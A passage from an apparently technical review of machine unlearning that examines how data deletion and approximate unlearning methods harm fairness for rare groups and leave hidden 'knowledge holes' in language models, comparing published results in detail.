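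In a separate test on CelebA, the team deleted 90% of the pictures of blond men and of non-blond women at the same time. Blond men's share of the training data fell from 0.8% to 0.1%, and accuracy on them fell by about 20 points. Non-blond women, the largest group, went from 44% of the data to 7%, but accuracy on them fell little. Deleting the same proportion of each group left roughly 140 pictures of blond men and about 7,000 of non-blond women.

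Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the largest loss in the table fell on the FairFace group, which was not rare. Deletion also changes the patterns in the remaining data. If most Black people in their twenties are removed from the training set while Black people of other ages stay, it will look as if Black people are seldom in their twenties. A classifier that learns this false pattern will guess a neighbouring age for Black people who are in their twenties.

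Another FairFace experiment supports this explanation. When the team deleted half of one group, that group lost 12.5 points after retraining. When they deleted half of each of 25 groups, accuracy on those groups fell by only 6.2 points, although they had removed far more data. Spreading the deletions out leaves the proportions closer to the original ones. (The comparison is rough, because the 25 groups were harder to classify to begin with.)

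### What approximate methods added

De Min and colleagues tested three existing approximate methods. L1-sparse continues training on the retain set while pushing many weights towards zero. SalUn selects half of the weights and trains them on images in the forget set with random labels. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set while keeping them close on the retain set.

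Their published averages are enough to separate the deletion effect (retrained minus original) from the method effect (unlearned minus retrained). All the numbers are changes in group accuracy, in percentage points:

| | Blond men, 10% deleted | Blond men, 90% | Waterbirds on land, 10% | Waterbirds on land, 90% | Black people 20–29, 10% | Black people 20–29, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion effect | −2.3 | −15.7 | −0.2 | −14.2 | −2.6 | −31.9 |
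| Method effect, L1-sparse | −8.3 | −1.5 | +0.5 | +8.2 | +0.7 | +13.9 |
| Method effect, SalUn | −5.2 | −0.4 | −24.1 | −10.9 | +0.8 | +5.7 |
| Method effect, SCRUB | +1.0 | +0.9 | −13.1 | −16.6 | +1.4 | +11.6 |

The 10% columns matter most for hidden harm. In Waterbirds, 10% of the group is five photographs. Retraining without them changed almost nothing, but SCRUB left accuracy on new pictures of waterbirds on land at 44.3%, compared with 57.4% after retraining. Overall accuracy was 86.9% with SCRUB and 87.1% with retraining, so someone checking only the average would have seen no problem. L1-sparse similarly lowered accuracy on blond men by 8.3 points relative to retraining, while overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points. SalUn's 24-point loss on the Waterbirds group would have been easier to spot, because overall accuracy fell by almost 9 points.

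In the same columns, none of the methods harmed the larger FairFace group. This is the best evidence so far that an approximate method can damage a rare group beyond what deletion requires while the average stays steady. However, it rests on two rare groups and three runs, and no method harmed both groups equally. SCRUB did not harm blond men, L1-sparse did not harm waterbirds on land, and SalUn harmed both groups but to very different degrees. The forgotten images also came from the group that was harmed, so the result provides no evidence about rare groups unrelated to the forget set.

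The large positive numbers are suspicious. A retrained model should be about as accurate on deleted images as on new ones, since it was trained on neither. After 90% deletion, the retrained FairFace model classified 38.5% of the deleted images correctly and 37.1% of new images from the same group. L1-sparse classified 57.1% and 51.0% correctly. This 6-point gap suggests that it retained information about some of the deleted images, so part of the group's apparent benefit probably came from incomplete forgetting.

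### Showing the survivors more often

De Min and colleagues' first remedy changes only how often the model sees each remaining example. For each group g, let

α(g) = g's share of the original training data / g's share of the retain set

During retraining, the chance of drawing a retained example is its group's α divided by the sum of α over all retained examples. Suppose a group has 100 of 1,000 examples and 90 of them are deleted. Its share falls from 10% to about 1.1%, so α is 9.1 for its 10 remaining examples and 0.91 for the other 900. Each of the 10 is therefore ten times as likely to be drawn as each of the 900, and the group again supplies 10% of the examples drawn.

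Reweighting undoes the false pattern in the retained data, but it can't replace the variety that has been lost. In Waterbirds, 90% deletion leaves about six pictures of waterbirds on land, and repeating them ten times as often mostly teaches the model those six pictures. The results fit this. The table also includes the team's own approximate method, MIU, used together with reweighting:

| Group | Share deleted | Original | Retrained | Retrained, reweighted | MIU, reweighted |
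|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 50% | 40.6% | 34.4% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| Blond men | 90% | 41.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% | 34.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 50% | 56.6% | 49.4% | 51.6% | 53.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 90% | 55.9% | 41.7% | 43.0% | 45.0% |
| Black people 20–29 | 50% | 71.2% | 58.7% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| Black people 20–29 | 90% | 69.0% | 37.1% | 53.9% | 63.5% |

At 90% deletion, reweighting recovered two-thirds of the loss for blond men and about half for the FairFace group, but only a tenth for waterbirds on land. It also worked on text. Deleting half of one group in MultiNLI, the sentence-comparison task, cut that group's accuracy from 59.3% to 50.8%, and reweighted retraining brought it back to 58.8%.

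MIU (mutual information-aware machine unlearning) avoids retraining. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, here how much the model's internal features Z reveal about an image's group G:

I(Z; G) = H(G) − H(G | Z)

H(G) is the uncertainty about the group before seeing the features, and H(G | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute this exactly for a deep network, so a small second network estimates it by learning to tell true pairs of features and groups from randomly matched ones. MIU then minimises

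retain loss + I(forget set) + λ × [I(retain set, now) − I(retain set, originally)]²

The middle term is the forget loss. Each group is defined partly by its label, so making the features uninformative about the group also removes the information that links the forgotten images to their labels. The last term keeps that erasure from spreading to the retained images. In practice, the method alternates between the forgotten and retained images for ten passes, with the forgetting steps ending after the fifth.

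Most of the benefit seems to come from reweighting. With half the group deleted, SCRUB plus reweighting reached 43.0% for blond men and 70.2% for the FairFace group, about as good as MIU. MIU was clearly better on waterbirds on land (53.7% against 44.3%).

MIU without reweighting also seems to forget poorly. A model that had forgotten the deleted images would do about as well on them as on new ones. In the FairFace test with half the group deleted, MIU without reweighting got 74.7% of the deleted images right but only 66.1% of new ones. The original model, which had trained on the deleted images, had nearly the same gap (79.0% and 71.2%). With reweighting, MIU got 71.6% and 70.3%. At 90% deletion the gap was 3.6 points even with reweighting, so some of MIU's lead over reweighted retraining there may come from images it was supposed to forget.

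### Invented people and a borrowed stereotype

Deletion can also create a stereotype that was absent from the original data. Orsingher and colleagues built a benchmark, FAIRGET, to test this in models that answer questions about pictures. It has 4,000 invented people, 40,000 generated photographs of them and about 225,000 questions and answers. The team balanced age, gender and ethnicity and assigned political views at random, so a person's face did not predict their politics. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Idefics3-8B, on half of the people and kept the other half to test for bias.

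The models then had to unlearn the data of, for example, half of the right-wing men. The demographic parity gap here is the difference between how often a model classifies unseen men as right-wing and how often it does so for other people. After the deletion, the men left in the data are mostly not right-wing, so a model may predict that men in general are not.

The paper's introduction contrasts a gap of 25.19 points for SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, with 6.35 for the team's own method, FAUN. Both figures come from Idefics3, but from different tests. SimNPO's is for right-wing men and FAUN's is for adults with low net worth. These are the gaps for like cases, after each model forgot half of the group:

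| Model and group | Original | Retrained | SimNPO | FAUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3, right-wing men | 7.08 | 22.00 | 25.19 | 1.02 |
| Idefics3, low-net-worth adults | 0.78 | 12.99 | 4.90 | 6.35 |
| Idefics3, single Asians | 9.08 | 8.18 | 9.83 | 5.72 |
| Idefics3, tall women | 1.43 | 22.46 | 0.29 | 10.57 |
| Qwen2.5, right-wing men | 4.25 | 30.42 | 6.61 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5, low-net-worth adults | 4.35 | 17.65 | 7.30 | 7.10 |
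| Qwen2.5, single Asians | 4.64 | 6.36 | 4.54 | 5.38 |
| Qwen2.5, tall women | 6.99 | 14.89 | 7.01 | 3.33 |

FAUN beat SimNPO in five of the eight cases, with an enormous difference in one of them. The retrained column matters more here. Retraining widened the gap in seven cases, by as much as 26 points, and SimNPO's gap was wider than the retrained model's in only two. Of the 18 points that SimNPO appears to add for right-wing men on Idefics3, about 15 are a deletion effect and 3 a method effect. (That split is uncertain. An appendix swaps the original and retrained figures between right-wing men and low-net-worth adults, which would make it about 12 and 12.)

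In this benchmark, the approximate methods were mostly fairer than retraining, probably in part because they removed less information. A model that retains some information about right-wing men is less likely to treat men as never right-wing. Before unlearning, Qwen2.5 correctly answered 75% of the questions about the right-wing men whose data was to be deleted. This fell to 17% with retraining, 35% with FAUN and 43% with SimNPO.

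Differences of a few points in the table probably mean little. When the team deleted 10%, 50% and 90% of the single Asians, the retrained Qwen2.5 model's gap was 9.9, 6.4 and 29.6 points, which suggests the results are quite noisy. A tiny gap can also come from a model that gets most questions wrong. Qwen2.5 trained to answer "I don't know" about low-net-worth adults had a gap of 0.04 points, but its accuracy on questions about *retained* people fell from 67% to 17%.

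For each person to be forgotten, FAUN averages the model's activations on questions about that person and subtracts the average for retained people. It adds the difference to the activations of retained examples and trains the model to still give those examples' answers. Activations that resemble those for the forgotten person then lead the model to give somebody else's details.

If the forgotten people are nearly all right-wing men, however, this difference also describes right-wing men in general. FAUN therefore splits the activations into independent directions and drops those along which the average of the whole forget set stands out most, on the assumption that they encode the group and not the individual. Unlike MIU, it needs no group labels. Without this step, the gap for right-wing men on Qwen2.5 was 23.3 points, so almost all of FAUN's advantage in that case depends on this step.

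Orsingher and colleagues also tried a less extreme mix, in which 75% of the people to be forgotten were right-wing men and the rest came evenly from all groups. On Qwen2.5, the gap was 20.2 points for SimNPO and 8.2 for FAUN.

### Why tables of records gave milder results

Earlier experiments on tables of personal records found much less damage. Zhang and colleagues used Adult (census records of 48,842 people, for predicting who earns over $50,000), Bank (records of 45,211 customers of a Portuguese bank) and COMPAS (records of 7,215 criminal defendants, for predicting reoffending). They defined advantaged and disadvantaged groups by sex, race or age, and deleted half of one group or the other. They then compared retraining, SISA and AmnesiacML. AmnesiacML stores the weight changes from every training batch and subtracts the changes made by batches that contained deleted records.

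Accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changed by less than 5%. Retraining changed fairness only slightly, and AmnesiacML had a similar effect. When deletions were spread evenly across everyone, at rates from 1% to 20%, fairness showed no clear trend.

One version of SISA puts the records most likely to be deleted into the same shards, so that fewer models need retraining. It had the most equal rates of favourable predictions across groups in nine of ten comparisons. Those rates are a separate measure from accuracy, which small shards can reduce for rare classes. This version also assumes that the company knows in advance which group will ask for deletions.

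Zhang and colleagues probably found mild effects because they deleted members of a group regardless of their label. Removing half of all women at random from a table of incomes leaves the share of high earners among women about the same. De Min and colleagues removed blond men but no other men, which cut the share of blond people among the men in the training data from about 2% to 0.2%. FAIRGET's forget sets are similar. Retraining therefore seems most dangerous when requests depend on both a person's group and what the model predicts. This could happen in practice, since people often ask Google to hide reports of crimes, and some models predict crime.

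In *Fair Machine Unlearning*, Alex Oesterling and colleagues also deleted records by group rather than by label. They used logistic regression on Adult, COMPAS and a survey of US high-school students, and deleted either minority records amounting to up to 10% of the training data or larger numbers of majority records, with groups defined by race. The minority makes up about 10% of Adult, so the largest minority deletion removed nearly all minority records, and performance fell drastically. Before that point, the ordinary unlearning methods became fairer on Adult as more minority records were deleted. The researchers suggest that this can happen when the deleted records are outliers.

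Oesterling and colleagues' own method starts from a model trained with a fairness penalty. To calculate the penalty, they add up the differences in score between every pair of people from different groups with the same true label, divide by the number of possible pairs and square the result. Each record affects many pairs, so earlier unlearning methods, which subtract each record's separate contribution, do not work. They derived an update that also corrects the pairs, and it ran 2 to 20 times faster than retraining with the same penalty. On the Adult dataset, both the update and retraining became erratic when almost no minority records were left, because a penalty that compares two groups needs enough people in each.

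### Match the retrained model or protect the group?

An unlearned model usually counts as successful if it behaves like the retrained one. De Min and colleagues add that it should keep the original model's accuracy on each group. These goals conflict whenever retraining lowers a group's accuracy, so how well a method rates depends on which goal is used.

In the CelebA results after 90% deletion, the choice of reference model determines which method ranks higher. SalUn without reweighting recognised 25.0% of blond men, and the retrained model recognised 25.4%. Averaged over the team's six measures, SalUn differed from the retrained model by only about 1 point, so it counts as near-perfect by the usual standard despite a 16-point loss for blond men. MIU with reweighting recognised 34.3% of blond men but differed from the retrained model by about 5 points on average. If the reference is instead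 a model retrained with reweighting, SalUn differs by 5.4 points and MIU by 1.2.

There is a good case for the usual standard of matching a model retrained without the deleted data. Deletion is supposed to leave a model as if it had never been trained on that data, and any other target makes it harder to tell whether deletion worked. A method that keeps a group's accuracy high may do so by retaining information about the people who left, as MIU without reweighting seems to have done. The usual standard also doesn't require anyone to decide which groups count or to record who belongs to them. And if most of a group withdraws its data, some loss of accuracy for that group is a legitimate consequence of respecting that decision.

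When deletion requests come mostly from one group, the members who stay get a worse service because others left, even though they didn't request any deletions. Oesterling and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which poorer results drive more of the group to withdraw, which makes the results poorer still. A company that must avoid discrimination is also responsible for the model it deploys, and an applicant whom that model wrongly rejects is still harmed even if a retrained model would have made the same mistake.

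Part of the dispute disappears once we allow for more than one way to retrain the model. Reweighted retraining uses no deleted photographs, and the only information it keeps from the deleted data is how many examples each group had. It satisfies the demand for deletion about as well as plain retraining does, and in CelebA and FairFace it avoids at least half of the harm. The effect of a deletion therefore depends on the training recipe, and an engineer who can choose a fairer recipe has little reason to imitate the plain one. Oesterling and colleagues similarly use retraining with a fairness penalty as their reference. Orsingher and colleagues score forgetting and retention against the retrained model but parity against a gap of zero.

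Waterbirds is the hard case because six photographs cannot replace 56, however they are weighted. Requiring a method to match the original accuracy on this dataset would favor methods that keep the influence of data they have to delete.

The original accuracy can also be too low a target. After deleting half of the blond men's images from CelebA, De Min and colleagues tried retraining with group-DRO, an established technique that gives extra weight to the groups on which the model currently does worst. The retrained model recognised 63.1% of blond men, compared with 40.6% for the original. They rejected it as a reference partly because accuracy on the forgotten images also rose, from 41.9% to 67.4%, which makes it hard to check whether another method has forgotten them. Group-DRO does not always help. In FairFace, it cut the chosen group's accuracy by 13.8 points and overall accuracy by 5.8.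 But in CelebA, if the only goal were to match the original accuracy, a 22-point improvement for the rarest group would count as an error.

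## What do unlearned language models lose that standard benchmarks miss?

Researchers can check every class in a classifier's fixed list for damage, but a language model can answer questions about almost anything, so they can't check everything it used to know. They usually run a benchmark such as MMLU and investigate any subject where the score drops, which is how Li and colleagues noticed the loss in virology. This works only for subjects the benchmark covers, so some researchers now search for the failures directly.

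### Searching for knowledge holes

Ko and colleagues call these failures "knowledge holes" and define them by four conditions. The prompt must be a valid, well-formed question. The original model must answer it well, and the unlearned model must answer it badly. Finally, the forget set must not contain the answer, because the unlearning would then be meant to remove it.

The last condition helps to separate method effects from deletion effects. For three of the four unlearning methods tested, the forget set was 50 harmful examples on subjects such as drug abuse and weapons. A model retrained without those 50 short texts would still be able to explain how to care for teeth, so if the unlearned model can't, the loss is almost certainly a method effect.

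Ko and colleagues searched in two ways. To find holes near the forget set, they had a language model take four keywords from each harmful example and write harmless questions around them. A text about mixing chemicals for a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. Another model then removed invalid questions and any that the forget set could help answer, which left 161 of 200. The fourth method, RMU, used biology papers as its forget set, and only 105 of 1,000 questions remained, probably because the papers contain so much harmless information.

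To find more distant holes, Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. A question-writing model, Llama-2-7B, turned starter questions into new ones, and a judge model assessed the unlearned model's replies. Valid questions earned more points the worse the reply was, up to 10 for gibberish, and invalid questions earned none. Varied questions earned extra points. The question writer learned to produce questions that broke that particular model. Ko and colleagues kept only the questions that had earned the full 10 points, filtered them as before and removed near-duplicates.

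All the methods except RMU are variations on gradient ascent and NPO. LLMU adds training to gradient difference so that the model gives irrelevant replies to harmful prompts. GAKL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on the retain set. NPOGD combines NPO with ordinary training on the retain set.

A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 10. A score of 1 usually means gibberish or an unfinished answer, and the original models scored 1 on no more than 1% of either set. The table gives the share of replies that scored 1, along with results on three standard benchmarks before and after unlearning. ARC-easy consists of multiple-choice science questions.

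| Method | Near questions failed | Distant questions failed | MMLU | ARC-easy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.2 | 79.9 → 69.2 | 6.70 → 5.08 |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.6 | 79.9 → 72.5 | 6.70 → 5.49 |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5 → 53.6 | 79.9 → 77.0 | 6.70 → 6.04 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 | 81.3 → 81.2 | 7.26 → 6.96 |

The two figures in the paper's summary, 75.2% and 98.7%, come from different methods, models and forget sets. Benchmark scores also changed more than the summary suggests. RMU's scores barely changed, and no method lost much on MMLU, but LLMU lost almost 11 points on ARC-easy and a quarter of its MT-Bench score, so those two tests would have revealed a problem. Benchmarks were worst at revealing the damage from RMU and, to a lesser extent, NPOGD.

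### How common are the holes?

The distant questions can't show how often an ordinary user would encounter a failure, because Ko and colleagues chose 75 questions that the unlearned model had already answered with gibberish. The 98.7% is 74 of those 75. Even if the model failed on only one harmless question in a thousand, a good enough search could assemble a set like this. The result proves that such failures exist and that a search can find them.

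After 600 training steps, an intermediate version of the LLMU model failed only 0.6% of the near questions and scored 6.32 on MT-Bench, close to the original model's score. But the search found distant questions on which the model averaged 1.27 out of 10.

The near questions are a fairer sample because Ko and colleagues wrote them without using any unlearned model. The failure rates of 32–75% are therefore reasonable estimates of how often unlearned models fail on harmless questions that share vocabulary with the forget set.

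How "distant" the failed questions were also depended on the method. For LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, the search found failures on cooking, history, folklore and entertainment, all far from drugs and weapons. RMU had the highest failure rate in the study, but nearly all of its failures concerned viruses, vaccines and related research, which are still close to the forgotten subject. A model retrained without the biology papers might also lose some of this knowledge, though it probably wouldn't answer in gibberish.

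The damage depends heavily on how much forgetting the engineer requires. At step 600, the LLMU model still gave harmful replies to 4% of the forget set, or two prompts out of 50. Eliminating those two replies took another 140 steps, during which failures on the near questions rose from 0.6% to 38.5%. Requiring perfect forgetting seems to have caused most of the measured damage in this case.

Ko and colleagues also reran LLMU, updating all the weights at a lower learning rate instead of using LoRA as in the main experiments. They repeated this three times and had three judge models score the replies. By the first judge's scores, about 24% of near questions and 61% of distant ones failed, and the other two judges gave similar figures. Average MT-Bench was 6.62, compared with 6.70 before unlearning. The failure rates are lower than in the main LLMU result, but this is better evidence of *hidden*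 damage because the benchmark held steady. However, the runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 2 points on a 10-point scale for the near-question score.

### Missing facts or broken answers?

Many of the replies look repetitive or irrelevant, rather than missing a fact as the word "hole" suggests. When asked how to wash one's hands, the GAKL model began with sound advice about soap and sanitiser containing at least 60% alcohol, then repeated the word "here" over and over. The LLMU model answered a question about healthy teeth with a remark about eating raw fish. On the distant questions, its replies averaged 2.69 out of 5 for fluency but only 1.07 for relevance, whereas the other methods' replies scored close to 1 on both. LLMU trains a model to answer harmful prompts with something irrelevant, and this seems to have affected its answers to harmless prompts too.

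Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, tested this more directly by asking the same harmless questions with and without text from the forgotten subject before them. A model unlearned with RMU scored 56.4% on ordinary MMLU questions. With a WMDP question placed before each one, it scored 29.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. In one example, the model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green. After a preface that mentioned biosecurity, it produced a few words of nonsense, even though the fact was still in the model.

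An irrelevant preface might distract any model, so unlearning may not explain the full 27-point drop. But the score for Ling and colleagues' method fell from 56.6% to 43.0% with the same preface. That drop was half the size, so at least half of RMU's drop was avoidable.

An unlearned model can fail on a harmless request because the answer would take the same form as the harmful answers it was trained to forget. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers stripped the harmful content from the answers in a forget set and kept the patterns, such as a list of steps or a phrase like "fill A with B". They then asked for harmless text that followed the same patterns, on topics such as cooking and gardening. A judge rated the original LLaVA-1.5-7B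 model's replies 7.17 out of 10. After unlearning with RMU, the rating fell to 1.47, although the model did about as well as before on two of three standard image benchmarks and dropped from 39.6 to 31.7 on the third. PO, which trains the model to refuse, lowered the rating to 3.96 and raised refusals of these harmless requests from 1% to 33%.

In tests by You et al., two of the four existing methods, RMU and PO, forgot well and kept their utility while losing quality on the harmless prompts, and they did so in both models. You et al. say that all four methods show this pattern, but their results for the other two don't fit it. NPO scored zero on all three image benchmarks, so the benchmarks did reveal its damage. KL-Min hardly forgot anything, leaving the success rate of harmful prompts at 60% on LLaVA, compared with 65% before unlearning. On the second model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it made harmful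 prompts *more* successful and left the quality of harmless replies intact.

Benchmarks miss so much partly because a model can pass a multiple-choice test while being unable to write a usable sentence. It only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others. In Ko and colleagues' results, scores on MT-Bench, which grades written answers, fell proportionally more than scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU for all four methods. When Krishnan and colleagues unlearned facts from OLMo-7B, performance on open questions fell, sometimes considerably, while scores on small versions of MMLU and HellaSwag (another multiple-choice test) didn't. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, recommends judging utility with the tests a company already runs before releasing a model, because the scores built into unlearning benchmarks may not match real use.

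A search that gives its highest reward for gibberish is unlikely to find lost obscure facts, because a model that has lost one will probably give a fluent wrong answer, such as a wrong date of birth. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of rarely seen knowledge, reports that models often fail this way on such questions even without unlearning.

### Attempts to fill the holes

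Ko and colleagues tried to fix the LLMU model by retraining it on the questions it had failed, using each of two training objectives. Ordinary training on good answers eliminated failures on the near questions and cut them to 10.6% on the distant ones. But harmful replies returned for 10% of the forget set, and a new search found other distant questions with a 65.5% failure rate. The second objective pulled the model's predictions on the failed questions towards the original model's. This fixed the failures more thoroughly, and the new search found a set with only a 15% failure rate, but it also largely undid the unlearning, with harmful replies returning for 90% of the forget set.

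They then tried prevention. They put 600 distant questions and 100 near ones into the retain set, unlearned again from the original model, searched for new holes and repeated the process twice more. The failure rates went like this:

| Round | Near questions failed | Newly found distant questions failed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| 1 | 8.1% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 27.6% | 91.7% |

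The first new round was supposed to protect 600 distant questions, but 62% of them still failed, down from 90%. Ko and colleagues conclude that fixing some failures causes others. That may be right, but they kept the retain set at 817 examples throughout, so the new questions replaced 700 of the original ones, and removing those could have caused some of the new damage. The large swings on near questions also resemble the variation between runs in their own rerun.

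Two other repairs change where unlearning pushes the model. The method from Ling and colleagues pulls the activations on forgotten text towards nearby activations on retained text, so that later layers still receive something they can process. RMU instead moves them in a direction unrelated to ordinary text. SPAR, a method from You and colleagues, removes the strongest shared patterns from the activations before applying the forget loss, on the assumption that these patterns encode grammar and structure rather than the harmful content. It also trains the model on the forget set's sentences with the content words masked and the picture blanked out.

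On LLaVA, no harmful prompts succeeded after unlearning with SPAR, and replies to harmless prompts scored 7.07, compared with 7.17 originally. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, replies to harmless prompts stayed just as good, but 80% of harmful prompts succeeded, up from 17% before unlearning. You et al. think that SPAR had treated the model's habit of refusing as one of the generic patterns, and that the smaller model had less capacity to separate structure from content.

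### Damage at increasing distance

A search for failures can't measure how damage is spread across the rest of a model's knowledge, because that requires choosing the test material without looking at the results. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, did this with Wikipedia text. They sorted passages into ten subject areas by meaning and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each area, 100 sets in all. After unlearning each set, they tested the model on the forgotten passages, other passages from the same subject, and passages from the other nine subjects.

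They measured damage by perplexity. If a text has n words or word pieces, and the model gave the i-th one probability pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The perplexity ratio is the perplexity after unlearning divided by the perplexity before, so 1 means no change. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the average ratio was 5.20 for forgotten text, 3.80 for text on the same subject and 2.42 for text on other subjects. For text on other subjects, the typical probability of the correct next word therefore fell to about 41% of its former value.

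Perplexity makes this look worse than it probably was. When Su and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages, the same models lost far less:

| Text | Perplexity ratio | Quiz accuracy before | Quiz accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 5.20 | 61.4% | 52.1% | −9.3 |
| Same subject | 3.80 | 57.9% | 54.3% | −3.6 |
| Other subjects | 2.42 | 59.0% | 56.2% | −2.9 |

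The quiz results have their own, slightly lower ratios of 4.97, 3.49 and 2.31. The model still answered most of the questions it could answer before, including those about the text it had supposedly forgotten. The order is the same in both columns, but the quiz shows hardly any difference between the same subject and other subjects. However, a model that produces broken output can still pass a multiple-choice test, so the quiz may understate the damage.

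Gradient ascent is also the crudest method, and this experiment used it without a retain loss to limit the damage. Su and colleagues also tried NPO and UNDIAL, which trains the model to imitate an adjusted version of its own predictions. Both caused far less damage but also far less forgetting. Even on the forgotten text, their ratio was only 1.05 to 1.65, compared with 5.20 for gradient ascent on Llama and 12.85 on Qwen2.5-7B. Comparing the methods' damage is therefore misleading without also comparing how much each made the model forget. The average damage still fell with distance for every combination of model and method.

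A different benchmark, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), groups retained questions by how similar they are in meaning to the forgotten topic. When a Llama model had to forget Steve Jobs's medical history, NPO cut accuracy from 52% to 28% in one group of retained questions, from 61.6% to 48% in a second and from 78.4% to 72.8% in a third, while the MMLU score rose by 0.2 points. The scores in the first group are all multiples of 4%, so it probably has 25 questions, and the drop would be six answers. The paper's own method, JensUn++, forgot the topic completely and kept all three groups within about 3 points of the original, so forgetting the topic didn't require this much damage.

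It is hard to tell which facts in natural text are related, so *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) generates artificial facts in an artificial language. Each fact consists of a subject, a relationship and an object. Iofinova and Alistarh, who also co-wrote the milder CelebA pruning study, trained a very small model of 31 million parameters on 120,000 subjects with six facts each. It learned about 95% of the facts. They then made it forget one whole relationship, the equivalent of everybody's employer, by training it to give the same answer for every subject.

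Accuracy on the other five relationships fell to between 70% and 80%. Iofinova and Alistarh had drawn every fact at random, so knowing a person's employer was no help in predicting their birthplace, and a model retrained without the first relationship should have done no worse on the rest. The drop therefore came almost entirely from the unlearning method. They found it surprising because the model could have kept its knowledge and simply learned to give one fixed answer to one kind of question. Changing only a single fact did almost no harm to the others.

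However, Iofinova and Alistarh had filled the model nearly to capacity, which may make facts interfere with one another more than they would in a large model. Retraining towards a fixed wrong answer also only roughly approximates the usual unlearning methods.

Another of their experiments complicates the idea that damage spreads to facts with related meanings. They made the first relationship fully determine the second, so that anyone who knew the first could work out the second. When they trained all the weights to forget the first, the second survived almost untouched, even though a person would consider the two facts very closely related.

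### Predicting damage before unlearning

If damage depends on the relation between the forget set and everything else, an engineer might be able to estimate it in advance. Su and colleagues built a predictor for this. They wanted to know what fraction of the forgetting would leak into a given set of other text:

leakage = log(ratio on the other text) / log(ratio on the forgotten text)

A value of 0 means no side damage, and a value of 1 means the damage to the other text was as great as the damage to the target. The formula gives about 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for other subjects when applied to the averages for gradient ascent on Llama.

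The predictor uses 80 features of the two sets of text, such as their length, vocabulary and variety, along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning. All of these are measured before unlearning, without access to the unlearned model. The strongest single feature was the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets. The further apart they were, the less damage the second set suffered. Longer passages in the forget set went with more damage, and so did passages that closely resembled each other.

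To test it, they hid one subject area completely. On Llama, the best of their three statistical models explained 71% of the variation in leakage there for gradient ascent, 58% for NPO and 87% for UNDIAL. But the choice of statistical model mattered a great deal. On Qwen with gradient ascent, one explained 75% and another 26%, and an engineer wouldn't know beforehand which to trust. NPO may have been hard to predict partly because it caused so little forgetting, and dividing by a number close to zero magnifies any noise.

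The predictor would be useful in practice even if it only got the order right, because engineers could then inspect the riskiest cases first, but it is unclear how well it does this. For UNDIAL on Llama, Su and colleagues report a rank correlation (where 1 is a perfect ordering) of at least 0.86 in one place and 0.59 in another, apparently from the same kind of test. They also give 2.15 as the ratio between the most and least harmful forget sets, but that is the same as the ratio between forgotten and distant text (5.20 divided by 2.42). It is therefore uncertain how much the choice of forget set matters, and their whole case for auditing forget sets depends on this.

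### Which retained facts go first?

None of this establishes whether unlearning damages rare knowledge more than common knowledge. As of December 2026, no published test appears to split the facts a language model should keep after unlearning by how often they occurred in its training data, or by the kind of people they concern.

Several studies come close to breaking down retention by rarity or group. Krishnan and colleagues sorted facts by frequency, but only the facts to be forgotten. Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, sorted real people by popularity, but they too used the split to study forgetting. Orsingher and colleagues balanced their invented people across groups, which would make a breakdown by group easy, but their main retention score is a single average over all the people the model should still remember.

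Some test sets instead favour well-known people. *Opt-Out* (2024), a study of forgetting individual people, tested whether models retained knowledge of each forgotten person's "neighbours", meaning people whose Wikipedia pages linked to and from that person's page. Only the neighbours with the ten most viewed pages were included. A model could pass that test even if it lost everything it knew about a forgotten politician's less famous colleagues.

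Su and colleagues' passages also lean towards well-covered subjects. Their sorting procedure required at least 200 similar passages to form a subject area, and they discarded passages that didn't fit, which probably included much of the tail data. In their regression predicting damage, test passages that were less similar to their nearest neighbours were associated with slightly more damage, a faint hint that tail data might be vulnerable. But the regression had many overlapping features, and all the passages came from dense areas.

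The other experiments do show that unlearning can damage common knowledge. The failures that Ko and colleagues found involve hand-washing, teeth and edible mushrooms, and those that You and colleagues found involve step-by-step instructions, one of the most common forms of writing on the internet. Closeness to the forget set is the best-supported predictor of damage so far, as we would expect from the gradient account in an earlier section. That closeness alone puts a rare fact at risk, and whether rarity adds to the risk is still an open question. The evidence from other ways of changing weights is mixed, since Merullo and colleagues' edit removed rare facts first, while compression sometimes spared them.

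One experiment by Krishnan and colleagues suggests that rarity could matter indirectly. They trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies and then unlearned some people's employers. Accuracy stayed at or above 99% on questions about people in the retain set, but fell by 25% on questions about people in neither the retain set nor the forget set. The comparison isn't clean, because the models' original training included the first kind of question but not the second. But if being in the retain set protects a fact, obscure facts are at a disadvantage, because a retain set can hold only a small fraction of what a model has learned and people tend to fill it with well-known material.

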